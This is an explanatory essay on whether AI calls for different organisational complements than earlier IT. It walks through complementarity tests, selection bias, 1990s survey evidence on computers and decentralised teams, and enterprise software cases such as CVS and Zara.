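# Does AI need a different kind of firm from earlier information technology?

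## What an organisational complement is and how to test for one

An organisational complement is a feature of a firm that raises the return to a technology and has a higher return itself when the firm uses that technology. Economists use the idea to explain why firms that spend similar sums on information technology (IT) get very different results. If decentralisation, which means letting workers, teams or sites make decisions instead of headquarters, complements computers, then a firm that installs computers but keeps every decision at headquarters will gain less than one that installs the same computers and hands decisions down.

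A recent claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) needs the opposite kind of firm from earlier IT. On this view, earlier IT most benefited large firms with standardised processes, which people write down and repeat identically across sites, whereas machine learning and generative models most benefit flat, decentralised firms that experiment. The main empirical source for the claim is *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), which compares how AI and IT knowledge spreads between American firms as workers change jobs.

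### Written rules and learned models

The claim is plausible because the two kinds of software are built differently. Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by the wage and subtracts tax at the legal rate. An accountant can check its answer by hand and expect it to be right at every site until the tax law changes. Much of the effort in getting value from such software goes into making the sites alike, so that one set of rules fits them all.

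In machine learning, developers choose a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm sets those numbers so that the formula's output matches past examples. Nobody writes the rule by hand. If a model predicts how many loaves a supermarket will sell tomorrow, a manager can learn almost nothing about its accuracy by reading the numbers inside it. The developers have to hold back some past sales, use the model to predict them and measure the errors. A model that does well in one shop may not do well in another, where the customers and promotions differ. Its accuracy can also fall over time. If a rival opens across the street, the old relation between past and future sales breaks down and the errors grow, even though the code has not changed. Generative models, which produce text, images or code, have usually been trained by a vendor before they reach a firm. But a firm that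 wants such a model to answer customers' complaints still has to test how often the answers are right, and test again when the vendor replaces the model.

Wang and colleagues build on this contrast. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs shared processes, such as purchasing and accounts, on shared data. Firms often install it using documented procedures and the vendor's training courses, so the installers gain explicit knowledge that is easy to transfer elsewhere. Fitting an AI model to a business requires knowledge that people seldom write down, about how the work flows, how the data came about and what users have an incentive to do. Wang and colleagues argue that developers gain this knowledge when they work closely with operations and experiment repeatedly, and are unlikely to gain it when AI development is separate from the front line.

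However, the need to test a model does not settle who should test it. A central team can try two versions of the bread forecast in randomly chosen shops, and sales records from five hundred shops may produce a better model than any one shop could build from its own. Conventional software also involves discovery, since a firm often learns whether an ERP system suits its work only after installing it. The context that matters may also belong more to an industry than to a firm. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) argues that AI benefits firms where their industry has rich data, relevant expertise and technology that firms have already integrated, and that its returns vary more systematically with those conditions than with general infrastructure.

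### Complementarity in numbers

Write f(t, p) for a firm's output, where t is 1 if the firm has the technology and 0 if it does not, and p is 1 if the firm uses the practice and 0 if it does not. Technology and practice are complements if

f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0).

The left side of the inequality is the gain from the technology in a firm that has the practice, and the right side is the gain in a firm that lacks it. The left side minus the right is the interaction, which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes, which make each other less useful. *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2003) gives the same condition, except that it also allows equality, and traces it to the mathematical theory of supermodularity, which Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied to firms in the 1990s.

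Some invented figures show what the definition does. Let output be 100 in a centralised firm with no new technology.

| | Centralised | Decentralised | Gain from decentralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| IT | 102 | 108 | 6 |
| AI | 98 | 109 | 11 |

IT adds 7 in the decentralised firm (108 − 101) and 2 in the centralised one (102 − 100), so the interaction is 5. AI adds 8 in the decentralised firm and subtracts 2 in the centralised one, so the interaction is 10. Reading along the rows, decentralising adds 1 without new technology, 6 with IT and 11 with AI, so the interactions are again 5 (6 − 1) and 10 (11 − 1). The definition runs in both directions because the two calculations give the same result.

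In this example both technologies work better with decentralisation, and AI depends on it more, so the centralised firm should buy IT but not AI. The two technologies would suit opposite kinds of firm only if IT and decentralisation were substitutes. That would be the case if the decentralised firm with IT produced 101 instead of 108. IT would then add nothing there and 2 in the centralised firm, an interaction of −2.

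A researcher with data only on AI who sees 100, 101, 98 and 109 would calculate an interaction of 10 and correctly conclude that AI and decentralisation are complements. But those four numbers would be the same whether IT's interaction was 5, −2 or 10. The claim that AI needs different complements from IT is about both interactions, so a study of AI alone cannot establish it, however good the study is. Comparing the adoption of AI with that of other technologies is not enough either. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which tabulates recent studies of AI in firms, lists a study of Danish firms that compares core AI and generative AI with other advanced technologies. That study covers which firms adopt each technology and how widely they deploy it, whereas the criterion here concerns what each technology yields once a firm has it.

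The difference between the AI and IT interactions also needs its own standard error. Suppose a study estimates the AI interaction at 10 and the IT interaction at 5, each with a standard error of 4. The AI estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold of about 2, while the IT estimate is 1.25 standard errors from zero, below the threshold. If the two estimates are independent, their difference of 5 has a standard error of about 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²), so it is less than one standard error from zero. The data are therefore quite compatible with no difference, and they do not show that decentralisation matters for AI but not for IT.

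The two interactions must also be in the same units. A researcher who measures IT by spending in 1995 and AI by job titles in 2020 has changed the measure, the period and probably the mix of firms along with the technology.

### Two tests and what misleads them

Economists have two standard tests for complements. In the adoption test, they check whether firms take up the technology and the practice together more often than they would by chance. If the combination is profitable, managers who know their business will tend to choose both. In the performance test, they check whether firms that combine the two have higher output than the sum of the separate effects would predict. This is the inequality above, with estimates in place of the f's.

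Cassiman and Veugelers ran both tests on a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers. They studied in-house research and buying technology from outside, but the method is the same for a technology and a practice. In the adoption test, the two activities had a positive correlation of 0.18, and 66% of the innovating firms did both. In the performance comparison, firms that did both earned 20.5% of their sales from new or substantially improved products, about 7 percentage points more than the others. The full performance test, which controlled for size, industry, exports and spending on innovation, also favoured complementarity (p = 0.035). But they described the results only as consistent with complementarity, because an unmeasured factor could have produced both patterns.

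Good managers may adopt new technology early and also delegate well, for unrelated reasons. The adoption test then shows a correlation even if neither choice makes the other more valuable. Whether the performance test is also biased depends on how good managers are spread across the four groups of firms. Suppose the true interaction is zero and good management adds 6 to output. If 20% of firms with neither feature are well managed, 50% of firms with only one and 80% of firms with both, good management adds 1.2, 3, 3 and 4.8 to the four averages. The false interaction is 4.8 − 3 − 3 + 1.2, which is zero. But if good managers cluster only where both features are present, so that the shares are 20%, 20%, 20% and 80%, the false interaction is 3.6.

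So the performance test withstands the simplest kind of selection but not a more specific kind. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) argues that a bias can distort the interaction only if it is confined to cases where the two factors are combined, and that agreement between the two tests is reassuring because they are open to different errors. Athey and Stern give a reason for caution in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (1998). The returns to each practice differ between firms in ways that researchers do not observe, and if those hidden returns are correlated, several procedures can err in the same direction, so the two tests could agree and both be wrong.

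Firm size can produce such a shared mistake. Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, work through the algebra. In their model a firm chooses how far to use two practices, x₁ and x₂, and the profit from each depends on a circumstance z. A term β₁₂x₁x₂ stands for complementarity. The profit-maximising level of the first practice is

x₁* = (β₁ + γ₁z + β₁₂x₂* + ε₁) / δ₁,

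where β₁ is the practice's average benefit, γ₁ is the effect of z on that benefit, ε₁ is whatever the researcher cannot see and δ₁ measures how fast the cost rises. If β₁₂ is positive, more of the second practice goes with more of the first, and that is what the adoption test picks up. But if z affects both practices, x₁* and x₂* move together even when β₁₂ is zero.

Suppose z is firm size, x₁ is spending on enterprise software and x₂ is standardisation. Large firms may gain more from the software because they have more sites to coordinate, and they may also standardise more for reasons unrelated to software. The adoption test will then find the two together even if they are not complements. The performance test will also be misleading, because the firms with both are mostly large ones, whose software would have paid off anyway. Adding size to the regression as an ordinary control does not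 fix this. The researcher has to let the returns to software and to standardisation vary with size, by including size multiplied by each. Among the published accounting studies that Masschelein and Moers checked, only two that used the performance test had made this kind of correction.

A firm's age causes a similar problem in studies of AI. A company founded in 2022 is likely to have few management layers because it is small, and likely to use AI because it had no older systems to replace. That alone produces a correlation between AI use and flat hierarchies. An old firm has to pay to convert its data and retrain its staff, so its early returns to AI look poor, and a careless reader may blame its hierarchy. Young firms that fail also drop out of many datasets, which makes flat firms look more successful than they are.

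The adoption test works when most firms have found the profitable combination of practices, whereas the performance test works when many have not, because it compares badly matched firms with well-matched ones. Masschelein and Moers, citing *Complementarity in Organizations* (2012) by Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, note that firms choose neither perfectly nor at random. They simulated samples of 300 firms in which each firm tried between 2 and 64 random combinations of practices and kept the best. The performance test was more likely to detect a real complementarity when firms tried few combinations, and the adoption test was more likely to do so when they tried many. Overall, they preferred the adoption test because the performance test too often reported complementarities that did not exist.

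This preference may not carry over to AI. Researchers often favour the performance test for new technologies, arguing that firms have not yet had time to choose well, and comparing an old technology with a new one makes the problem worse. If decentralisation is more strongly correlated with IT than with AI, IT may need it more, or the difference may only reflect the decades firms have had to learn what suits IT.

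One remedy is to use data that follow the same firms over many years. A researcher can then remove whatever is constant about each firm, such as a lasting difference in management quality, but not the effect of a new chief executive who changes everything at once. Another remedy is an instrument, which is something that pushes firms towards a practice and affects output in no other way. *Complementarity of Performance Pay and Task Allocation* used regional differences in how steeply income tax rises with earnings as an instrument for performance pay, and found that performance pay and decentralised decisions are complements. In *The Extroverted Firm*, Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (2012) asked firms what hindered organisational change, including work rules, employment contracts and culture, and used the answers as instruments for the firms' practices. These instruments are less convincing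 because a rigid culture could easily lower output directly.

### Layers, decision rights, standardisation and experimentation

Even a sound test gives evidence only about the feature the researcher measured, and the claim about AI combines four separate features. A flat hierarchy has few management layers for a firm of its size. Decision rights determine who may make decisions, and a firm is decentralised if workers, teams or sites have them. Standardisation is how far people across the firm follow the same written procedures. Experimentation means trying variants of a product or process, measuring the results and keeping what works.

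If AI suits "flat, decentralised firms that experiment", it is hard to say whether a firm with only some of those traits should do well or badly. For example, a chain of eighty coffee shops might be flat, with a manager in each shop, four regional managers and an owner, but highly centralised, because the owner sets the menu, prices and staffing rota. It might also be standardised, with every shop following the same written recipes, and still experiment, with headquarters trying a new price in ten randomly chosen shops each month and comparing the sales. A large hospital can be nearly the opposite, with many layers of administrators above senior doctors who decide for themselves how to treat each patient.

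Published measures often blur these distinctions. Wang and colleagues describe flat organisations as having both fewer managerial layers and greater employee autonomy, so the coffee chain fits one part of the definition but not the other. The decentralisation score that Tambe and colleagues used for 253 firms adds up six survey items. Four concern teams: self-managed production teams, team-building, promotion for teamwork, and quality circles or other employee involvement groups. The other two concern how far individual workers set their own pace and methods. None counts management layers, so an executive who removed a layer of middle managers because of that score would be changing something it did not measure.

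Researchers who measure each organisational feature separately can also test the features in combination, which matters because they may complement each other. For example, running experiments may be worth little to a team that has no authority to act on the results. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on complementarities in organisations, calls for studying several elements together for this sort of reason. A single score for "modern" organisation is a poor way to do that, because a high return to the score could come from any item in it.

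## Computers and decentralised work teams, 1987 to 2002

The economists who first asked what kind of firm suits computers expected several features to matter together. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, described manufacturers giving up mass production to make many products, improve quality and respond quickly to the market. In their model, a firm chooses its equipment and organisation jointly, and a fall in the price of IT encourages it to adopt all of these changes together.

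### Flexible machines and short production runs

Some invented figures show why flexible machines and short production runs belong together. A factory sells 10,000 units of a product each year, and storing one unit for a year costs $2. Switching the old machine from one product to another costs $400, while switching a computer-controlled machine costs $4. If the factory makes 2,000 units at a time, it switches five times a year and has 1,000 units in store on average. If it makes 200 at a time, it switches fifty times and stores 100. The yearly cost of switching and storage is then:

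| | Runs of 2,000 | Runs of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | $4,000 | $20,200 |
| New machine | $2,020 | $400 |

Suppose the new machine costs an extra $3,000 a year. A factory that buys it but keeps its long runs saves $1,980, which does not cover the extra cost. A factory that shortens its runs on the old machine loses $16,200. A factory that does both saves $3,600, so the changes are profitable together even though each loses money alone, and a manager who tried them one at a time would reject both.

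Standard calculus works badly in such cases because it involves searching for the best choice in small steps, and here the first step in either direction makes things worse. Milgrom and Roberts used a mathematical method that does not require smooth choices or steadily diminishing returns.

Short runs also affect how a firm should pay and direct its workers. Under piece rates, which pay workers for each unit they make, operators lose money every time they stop to switch products. If a machine can switch in minutes, letting the operator decide when to switch may be quicker than waiting for a planner.

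In *Beyond Computation*, a review of the early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) made a similar argument about information. A hierarchy needs fewer lines of communication. A boss with nine subordinates needs nine, whereas ten people who all talk to one another need 45. They noted that the cost of automated information processing had fallen by more than 99.9% since the 1960s, and doubted that practices from the earlier period would still be best. They thought simple, standardised products suited the inflexible machinery firms had before computers. But that point is about products, and a firm can make varied products by following the same written procedure every time.

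### New machines under old habits

Brynjolfsson and Hitt illustrate the problem with a large manufacturer of medical products, which they call MacroMed to hide its identity. MacroMed wanted to offer more variety and customisation, and it invested heavily in computer-integrated manufacturing. Its managers also abolished piece rates, gave workers authority to schedule the machines and encouraged more teamwork and more contact with customers and suppliers.

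The new system fell well short of what management had expected. The machines were flexible enough for line workers to run them much like the old ones, and the workers kept many of their old habits, though they had no wish to obstruct the change. One worker believed that the way to get more done was to switch products as seldom as possible. That had been good advice for the old equipment, but on the new equipment it led to large stocks of half-finished goods and wasted the flexibility the company had paid for, as in the bottom left cell of the table above.

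Management eventually put the equipment in a new site with hand-picked young employees who knew little about the old practices. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

Workers at the first site had formal authority over scheduling and used it to schedule long runs. So giving workers authority did not help until they understood what the new machines were for. The case cannot show how much each change contributed, because the second site had different staff as well as different habits, and carefully selected employees might have raised output with any equipment.

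### The survey of 1995 and 1996

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for the same pattern across many firms. They reported that IT, workplace reorganisation, and new products and services were complementary. The working paper of the same title describes the data and a simple version of the productivity test.

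In 1995 and 1996 the researchers surveyed senior human resources managers, or people those managers chose, at about 400 large American firms. About 55% of the firms were in manufacturing, mining or construction, and the rest were in services. The researchers asked about production employees at each firm's most typical site, then matched the answers to company accounts and to a commercial database of computer hardware covering 1987 to 1994.

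Their index of decentralised, team-based work has the same six items that Tambe and colleagues later used. The average answers show how far the typical firm had gone:

| Item | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Use of self-managing teams | 1 to 5 | 2.11 |
| Use of employee involvement groups | 1 to 5 | 2.85 |
| Use of team-building activities | 1 to 5 | 2.95 |
| Promotion for teamwork | 1 to 5 | 3.59 |
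| Who decides the pace of work (3 = workers) | 1 to 3 | 1.33 |
| Who decides the method of work (3 = workers) | 1 to 3 | 1.39 |

Workers had little say over pace or method at most of these firms. Even a firm one standard deviation above the average for workers' say over method scored only 1.77, below the midpoint of 2. The researchers put the items on a common scale and added them up, so "decentralised" in this research means more decentralised than other large American firms of the mid-1990s, many of which left such decisions mostly to managers.

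For the adoption test, the researchers compared firms while controlling for industry, number of employees and the mix of production jobs. They measured IT in six ways: the share of workers using computers, the share using email, the degree to which work was computerised, the value of the firm's computers, their processing power and the number of PCs. The index correlated positively with all six, each significant at the 1% level.

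Results for the individual items in the index were less consistent. Self-managing teams and worker control over methods also correlated with every IT measure at the 1% level. Worker control over pace correlated only weakly with the survey's measures of computer use and had no significant correlation with the hardware database. The survey also covered who dealt with production problems, which was not part of the index, and the answers had no significant correlation with any IT measure. So computer-intensive firms gave workers more say over some decisions, but the data do not show that they did so for every kind of decision.

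The survey recorded what share of employees were managers, but not how many layers of management each firm had. The share of managers was higher in firms with more IT, and the correlation was at least marginally significant for five of the six measures. This makes it hard to cite the study as evidence that computers favoured firms with fewer managers. But a firm can have many managers in few layers, so the data don't show whether these firms had flat or tall hierarchies.

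### Productivity with and without a match

For the performance test, Bresnahan and colleagues split the firms at the median on IT and again on the index, and compared the output of the four groups after allowing for labour, capital, industry and year. Relative to firms low on both, the estimates in the working paper were:

| | Less decentralised | More decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Less IT | baseline | 0.4% higher |
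| More IT | 0.2% higher | 6.6% higher |

Neither feature did much alone. The interaction between them is about 6 percentage points. If the estimates for the four groups are independent and about equally precise, its standard error is just under 3 points, which puts it a little over two standard errors from zero. Firms also tended to have similar levels of both features, with 60% of the observations either high on both or low on both.

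Brynjolfsson and Hitt gave similar figures in their review. Firms high on both IT and decentralisation were on average 5% more productive than firms high on only one. Firms more decentralised than the median had an IT elasticity (the percentage rise in output associated with a 1% rise in IT) 13% greater than the median firm's, and they invested 10% more in IT. Investors also seem to have noticed the combination. For each standard deviation increase in decentralisation, a dollar of computer capital was associated with an extra $2 to $5 of stock market value.

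Decentralised work was associated with higher output only in firms with skilled workers. Firms with both produced 3.7% more than firms with neither, while firms with decentralised work and less skilled workers produced 4.8% less, and firms with skilled workers and centralised work produced 5.2% less. Similarly, firms high on both IT and skill produced 4.2% more than firms low on both, and firms high on only one produced about 3% less. A firm with few computers, less skilled workers and centralised decisions could therefore do reasonably well, and might have lost output by changing only one of these.

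Firms with only computers or only skilled staff did worse than firms with neither, and Bresnahan and colleagues used these losses to answer the objection that successful firms simply have more of everything. A windfall might pay for both and also raise measured productivity, but it would not explain the losses. Because mainframes and servers "make terrible toys", the researchers also doubted that firms bought them as a perk.

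The first of those answers works for skill but not for the pairing of IT with decentralisation. In that pairing, firms high on only one feature were about as productive as firms high on neither, and only firms high on both were more productive. The same pattern would appear if good managers were concentrated in the firms with both, so the productivity table fits complementarity well but cannot rule out this kind of selection.

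### One snapshot of each firm

The researchers had hardware data for each year from 1987 to 1994 but measured organisation only once, after 1994, so they applied each firm's single organisation score to every year. A firm that formed its first teams in 1993 would count as decentralised in 1987, even if its workers had no say in decisions then.

Recent reorganisation was probably common. The working paper cites Paul Osterman's survey of 694 managers, in which 49.1% of establishments had introduced teams in the five years before 1992. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the score can therefore stand for the amount of recent reorganisation as well as the level of decentralisation. But a single score cannot show whether reorganisation came before or after the computers, or whether a particular firm's return to IT rose once it had decentralised.

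Firms that scored high on decentralisation in the mid-1990s had been adding IT faster than their competitors, which comes closer to a test over time than the other results. When the researchers also controlled for how education affected IT growth, the estimate grew but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Other studies from the period tracked productivity over time but not organisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitt used data on more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the measured benefits of extra computers were about equal to their cost, and over longer periods they were two to eight times as large. Slow and costly reorganisation would explain the delay, but so would retraining or new software, and these data cannot separate the three.

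A later study, *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, followed a large, nationally representative sample of workplaces over time and corrected for unrecorded differences between them. It also found large returns to computer use. But computers and organisational redesign could be either complements or substitutes, and the gains from redesign depended on the industry. The American result may therefore be an average over industries in which decentralisation helped and others in which it did not.

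### Attention to outside information

Authority to make decisions is more useful to workers who know what customers want and what competitors are doing. Tambe and colleagues tested this with a 2001 survey. They approached 1,309 large and medium-sized American firms, and 19.3% replied.

They added a measure of "external focus", meaning the practices a firm uses to detect changes outside it. Its five items were comparing performance with competitors, bringing in new technology, putting customers, suppliers or partners on project teams, involving executives in recruitment, and paying more to attract new employees. The last two were included because people who change jobs bring knowledge with them. The items are only weakly correlated (a reliability score of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect), which the researchers attribute to firms in different industries learning about the outside world in different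 ways.

The casino company Harrah's, for example, used IT to track how customers gambled and designed offers for the most valuable ones. It also changed the incentives of its service staff so that they would keep those customers happy. Without the new incentives, much of the information might have gone unused.

In the sample, external focus, decentralisation and IT tended to occur together, and firms with all three were better at developing new products. The output elasticity of IT was about 0.07 higher in firms one standard deviation above the mean on both external focus and decentralisation than in the average firm. A 10% increase in IT would therefore go with an output gain about 0.7 percentage points larger in those firms. In a 2008 conference version, Tambe and colleagues reported that IT significantly raised productivity only in firms with both traits.

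External focus is the closest thing to a measure of experimentation in this research, but a firm can study its competitors every month without ever trying two versions of a product and comparing the results. The later survey also does not independently confirm the earlier one, because Brynjolfsson and Hitt worked on both, and the two shared many questions and the same index of decentralisation.

### What this does to the contrast with AI

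Bresnahan and colleagues studied the returns to a firm's own computers and found that higher returns went with decentralised teamwork. They did not study how knowledge spreads between firms, although Wang and colleagues cite their 2002 article, along with several others, for the view that IT knowledge typically spreads from large firms with codified routines and standardised workflows. Nearly all the firms in the 2002 article were large, so it could not show that IT suited large firms better than small ones. Some evidence in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review points the other way, since average firm size fell in industries that invested more in IT.

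The later reading is partly right, because the working paper does describe computers as making office work more routine and regular. It gives the example of early billing software that sent customers bills for $0.00, which a human clerk would have known not to do. Programmers could write a better rule, or the firm could let a clerk overrule the system. In this account, software takes over the simple decisions and applies one rule to all of them, while employees get more authority over the exceptions. A firm can therefore standardise some tasks and decentralise others in the same reorganisation.

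The survey gives slight evidence that the two coexisted. The researchers asked some of the firms how uniform their practices were, and 65% of those firms said that all their production workers had the same ones. The researchers used this to check that one site could represent the whole firm. They did not test whether uniformity raised the return to IT, so the study does not show whether standardisation was a complement to IT.

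Decentralisation is probably not what sets AI apart from earlier IT. If AI benefits decentralised firms more, that repeats the main finding about the general-purpose computers of 1987 to 1994, unless decentralisation matters more for AI than it did for them. AI might still differ in this respect from one kind of IT, because the hardware database recorded mainframes and PCs but not what firms ran on them. A company whose sites all shared one purchasing system could look the same as a company whose teams each built their own spreadsheets.

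## Enterprise software and standardised processes, 1995 to 2018

Enterprise software is the best evidence for calling earlier IT a technology of standardisation. Until the early 1990s, a company that wanted its purchasing, stock and accounts in one system had to develop that system itself. In 1992 the German company SAP released R/3, an ERP system that firms could buy, and other vendors soon offered packages for different industries and sizes of firm. In *Scale without Mass*, Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007) argue that these packages, together with the internet, let a firm copy a better way of working to all its sites quickly and almost exactly. They cite an estimate that enterprise systems made up as much as three-quarters of American companies' IT spending.

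### One change in four thousand pharmacies

In 2002 the pharmacy chain CVS was worried about how many customers it was losing, and a team looked for the causes. About an hour before a customer wanted to collect a prescription, CVS's computer system checked that the drug was safe for them and then checked their insurance. If the prescription passed both checks, staff could fill it in under five minutes. But 17% of prescriptions had a problem at the insurance check, and staff could not solve most of these without the customer, who was no longer at the counter.

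The team moved the insurance check to the start of the process, when the customer handed in the prescription. Most of the problems had simple causes, such as a wrong date of birth or a new employer, and staff could now fix them on the spot. CVS wrote the new sequence into its pharmacy software, and within a year more than 4,000 pharmacies were using it. Customer retention and satisfaction rose significantly.

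Once the software ran the checks in sequence, pharmacists did not have to remember the order, and headquarters had less need to inspect each shop to find out whether it had changed. Chains had tried this before with simpler software. Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell its shops when to mix each batch, when to throw out unsold cookies and what to ask job applicants.

Copying of this kind favours large firms. Suppose an improvement costs $2 million to work out and program, and is worth $5,000 a year to each pharmacy. A chain of 4,000 pharmacies gains $20 million a year, while a chain of 40 gains $200,000 and needs ten years to recover the cost. Copying also favours firms whose sites are alike. If every CVS pharmacy had had its own software and routine, the team would have had to redo its work for each one. So standardisation probably raised the return on the software, and the software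 made it cheaper to standardise, as expected of complements.

Standardising the process did not require CVS to decide everything centrally, and some firms have used shared systems to decentralise decisions. The Spanish clothing retailer Zara let managers at more than 750 stores place their own orders based on what they thought would sell locally, using the same technology, templates and deadlines everywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Zara to argue that a firm can copy its processes across sites and still decentralise many important decisions. They expect IT to centralise decisions that depend on numbers and routines, and to decentralise those that depend on local knowledge people cannot easily write down.

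### Turnover and concentration after 1996

If firms can copy improvements this easily, industries should become more concentrated and their leading firms should change places more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive this from a model of two rival chains with a branch in every city, where the cheaper branch wins all of a city's customers. When neither chain can copy its best branch, costs vary from branch to branch and each chain wins some of the cities. When both can copy perfectly, the chain with the better process wins every city until its rival finds an even better one and takes them all.

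The researchers looked for both effects in 61 American industries from 1987 to 2004. They measured turnover as the average number of places a firm moved each year in its industry's ranking by sales or enterprise value (roughly, the value of its shares and debt minus its cash). They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.5 when two firms each have half the market, and 0.82 when one has 90% and the other 10%. They then compared industries by how much of their capital was IT.

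The evidence on turnover is fairly strong. Firms in IT-intensive industries changed rank more than firms in less IT-intensive industries throughout the period, and the gap widened after 1996. Five of the six estimates of that widening were significant at the 5% level, and the sixth was significant at the 10% level.

The evidence on concentration is weaker. Concentration grew faster after 1996 in industries generally, but the extra acceleration in IT-intensive industries was significant only in models that gave more weight to industries with more employees. Even those estimates suggest that concentration in IT-intensive industries had been growing more slowly than elsewhere and then grew at about the same rate. In the weighted model for sales, the coefficient on IT intensity was −1.85 up to 1996 and rose by 2.07 afterwards, to about 0.2. This is close to zero, so it does not support the paper's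 statement that IT-intensive industries concentrated more quickly than others after 1996.

The researchers also did not observe any copying in these data. Their measure covers IT capital of every kind, and they did not measure how standardised firms' processes were. They acknowledge that they cannot show conclusively that IT caused the changes.

*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023) offers better evidence than the 2002 survey article that earlier IT suited large firms, because it follows about 5,000 American firms in census data. It reports that IT investment was associated with higher sales and more concentrated markets, while its effects on employment were smaller and less clear. Larger firms benefited disproportionately, which the researchers attribute to copying processes across sites and markets. To support a causal reading, they used the share of sedentary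 workers in each industry as an instrument for IT, as an article in ProMarket explains. This works only if industries with many desk workers had no other reason to produce larger firms, which is a strong assumption.

### Common problems and rare ones

A system that standardises routine steps does not determine who should handle the exceptions. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model in which a hierarchy exists to reduce how much people have to learn. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager. It would be wasteful to train every worker for a problem each sees once a year, or to interrupt a manager fifty times a year with the same question.

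Suppose a machine operator meets four types of problem, which come up 50, 20, 5 and 1 times a year. Training the operator to solve one type costs $1,000 a year, and each request for help takes up $100 of a manager's time. The operator should learn a type if the training costs less than the manager's time it saves. That is true of the two most common types, which would otherwise take up $5,000 and $2,000 of the manager's time a year, but not of the other two, which would take up $500 and $100.

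| | Training per type | Cost of a request | Types the operator learns | Requests a year | Manager's time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | $100 | 2 | 6 | $600 |
| Cheaper information | $400 | $100 | 3 | 1 | $100 |
| Cheaper communication | $1,000 | $40 | 1 | 26 | $1,040 |

An operator handles more alone when software makes it cheaper to find the answer, but handles less, leaving more decisions to the manager, when a better network makes it cheaper to ask. Cheaper information also lets each manager support more operators. Cheaper communication can raise or lower that number, because operators ask more often but each question takes less time. If the cost of a request had fallen only to $60, the operator would still have learned two types, and the cost of the manager's time would have dropped to $360.

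Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, set out a simple version of the model with two levels. (A journal published the paper in 2014.) Problems lie on a line from 0 to 1, the most common first, and a worker learns all those up to z. Profit per worker is

1 − w − az − h(1 − F(z))M,

where 1 is the worker's output, w is the wage, a is the cost of learning, F(z) is the share of problems the worker can solve, h is the manager's time per request and M is what a manager costs in pay and training. The firm does best where

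a = h · f(z) · M,

with f(z) standing for how often the last problem the worker learned comes up. Because f(z) falls as z rises, a lower a means a higher z, and a lower h means a lower z. One manager can support 1 / [h(1 − F(z))] workers.

Bloom and colleagues use nurses and ambassadors to illustrate how technology can change who makes a decision. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they have better access to information. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because asking their governments took too long, but now they can get an answer quickly. The same reasoning applies to plant managers, who can either decide on an investment themselves or refer it to headquarters.

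### ERP, design software and intranets

Bloom and colleagues tested the model on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees, and 45% of those they approached took part. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers. The researchers matched the answers to a commercial database that recorded software and networks as well as the kind of hardware data Bresnahan and colleagues had used.

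They measured plant managers' autonomy with four questions: how much a manager could invest without asking headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They counted workers as autonomous if they mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task. Span of control was the number of people who reported directly to the plant manager.

The researchers treated ERP as a sign that managers could get information more easily. They treated computer-aided design and manufacturing software (CAD/CAM), which helps workers solve design and production problems, as a sign that workers on the shop floor could do the same. They treated intranets, which they identified by leased lines or similar connections between a firm's sites, as a sign of easier communication.

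ERP appears to do more to inform managers than to carry orders from headquarters. In a separate survey, IT managers in Germany and Poland rated statements about their ERP systems from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.8 for giving managers more and better information, and 2.8 for passing on information and directives to employees faster.

With controls for industry, country, size, education and computers per employee, the estimates were:

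| | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | 0.19 standard deviations higher | – | – |
| CAD/CAM | – | 10 percentage points more likely | 28% wider |
| Intranet | 0.19 standard deviations lower | 4 points less likely (not significant) | 2% narrower (not significant) |

Computers per employee had no clear relationship with the plant manager's autonomy. In the model, this is because a computer makes it easier both to look things up, which increases autonomy, and to ask others, which reduces it. Earlier studies of hardware may therefore have averaged over technologies with opposite effects on autonomy.

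The results for plant managers are more solid than those for workers. CAD/CAM was rare, with an average presence of 3% in a sample of 614 firms, equivalent to about 18 firms. Under 8% of firms had autonomous workers. About a third of the sample had ERP, so the ERP result rests on far more variation.

Plants with independent managers might have been keener to buy ERP, so the researchers used distance from SAP's headquarters in Walldorf, near Heidelberg, as an instrument, because new technologies tend to spread outwards from where they began. Among 161 firms in continental Europe, those farther away were less likely to have ERP, and the estimated effect of ERP on autonomy was 1.88 standard deviations. This is about ten times the estimate without the instrument and seems too large to take literally. Distance is also a weak predictor of ERP, with an F-statistic of about 5, where economists usually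 want at least 10. Reassuringly, distance predicted the use of SAP's product but not its rivals' products, so it probably does not reflect a general tendency for firms near Heidelberg to use more software. The researchers say that their instruments are less powerful than they would like.

These adoption tests show that ERP and local autonomy went together, but not that plants with both were more productive. The researchers also didn't count management layers. A wider span of control usually means fewer layers in a firm of a given size, but the span result covers only one manager in each plant.

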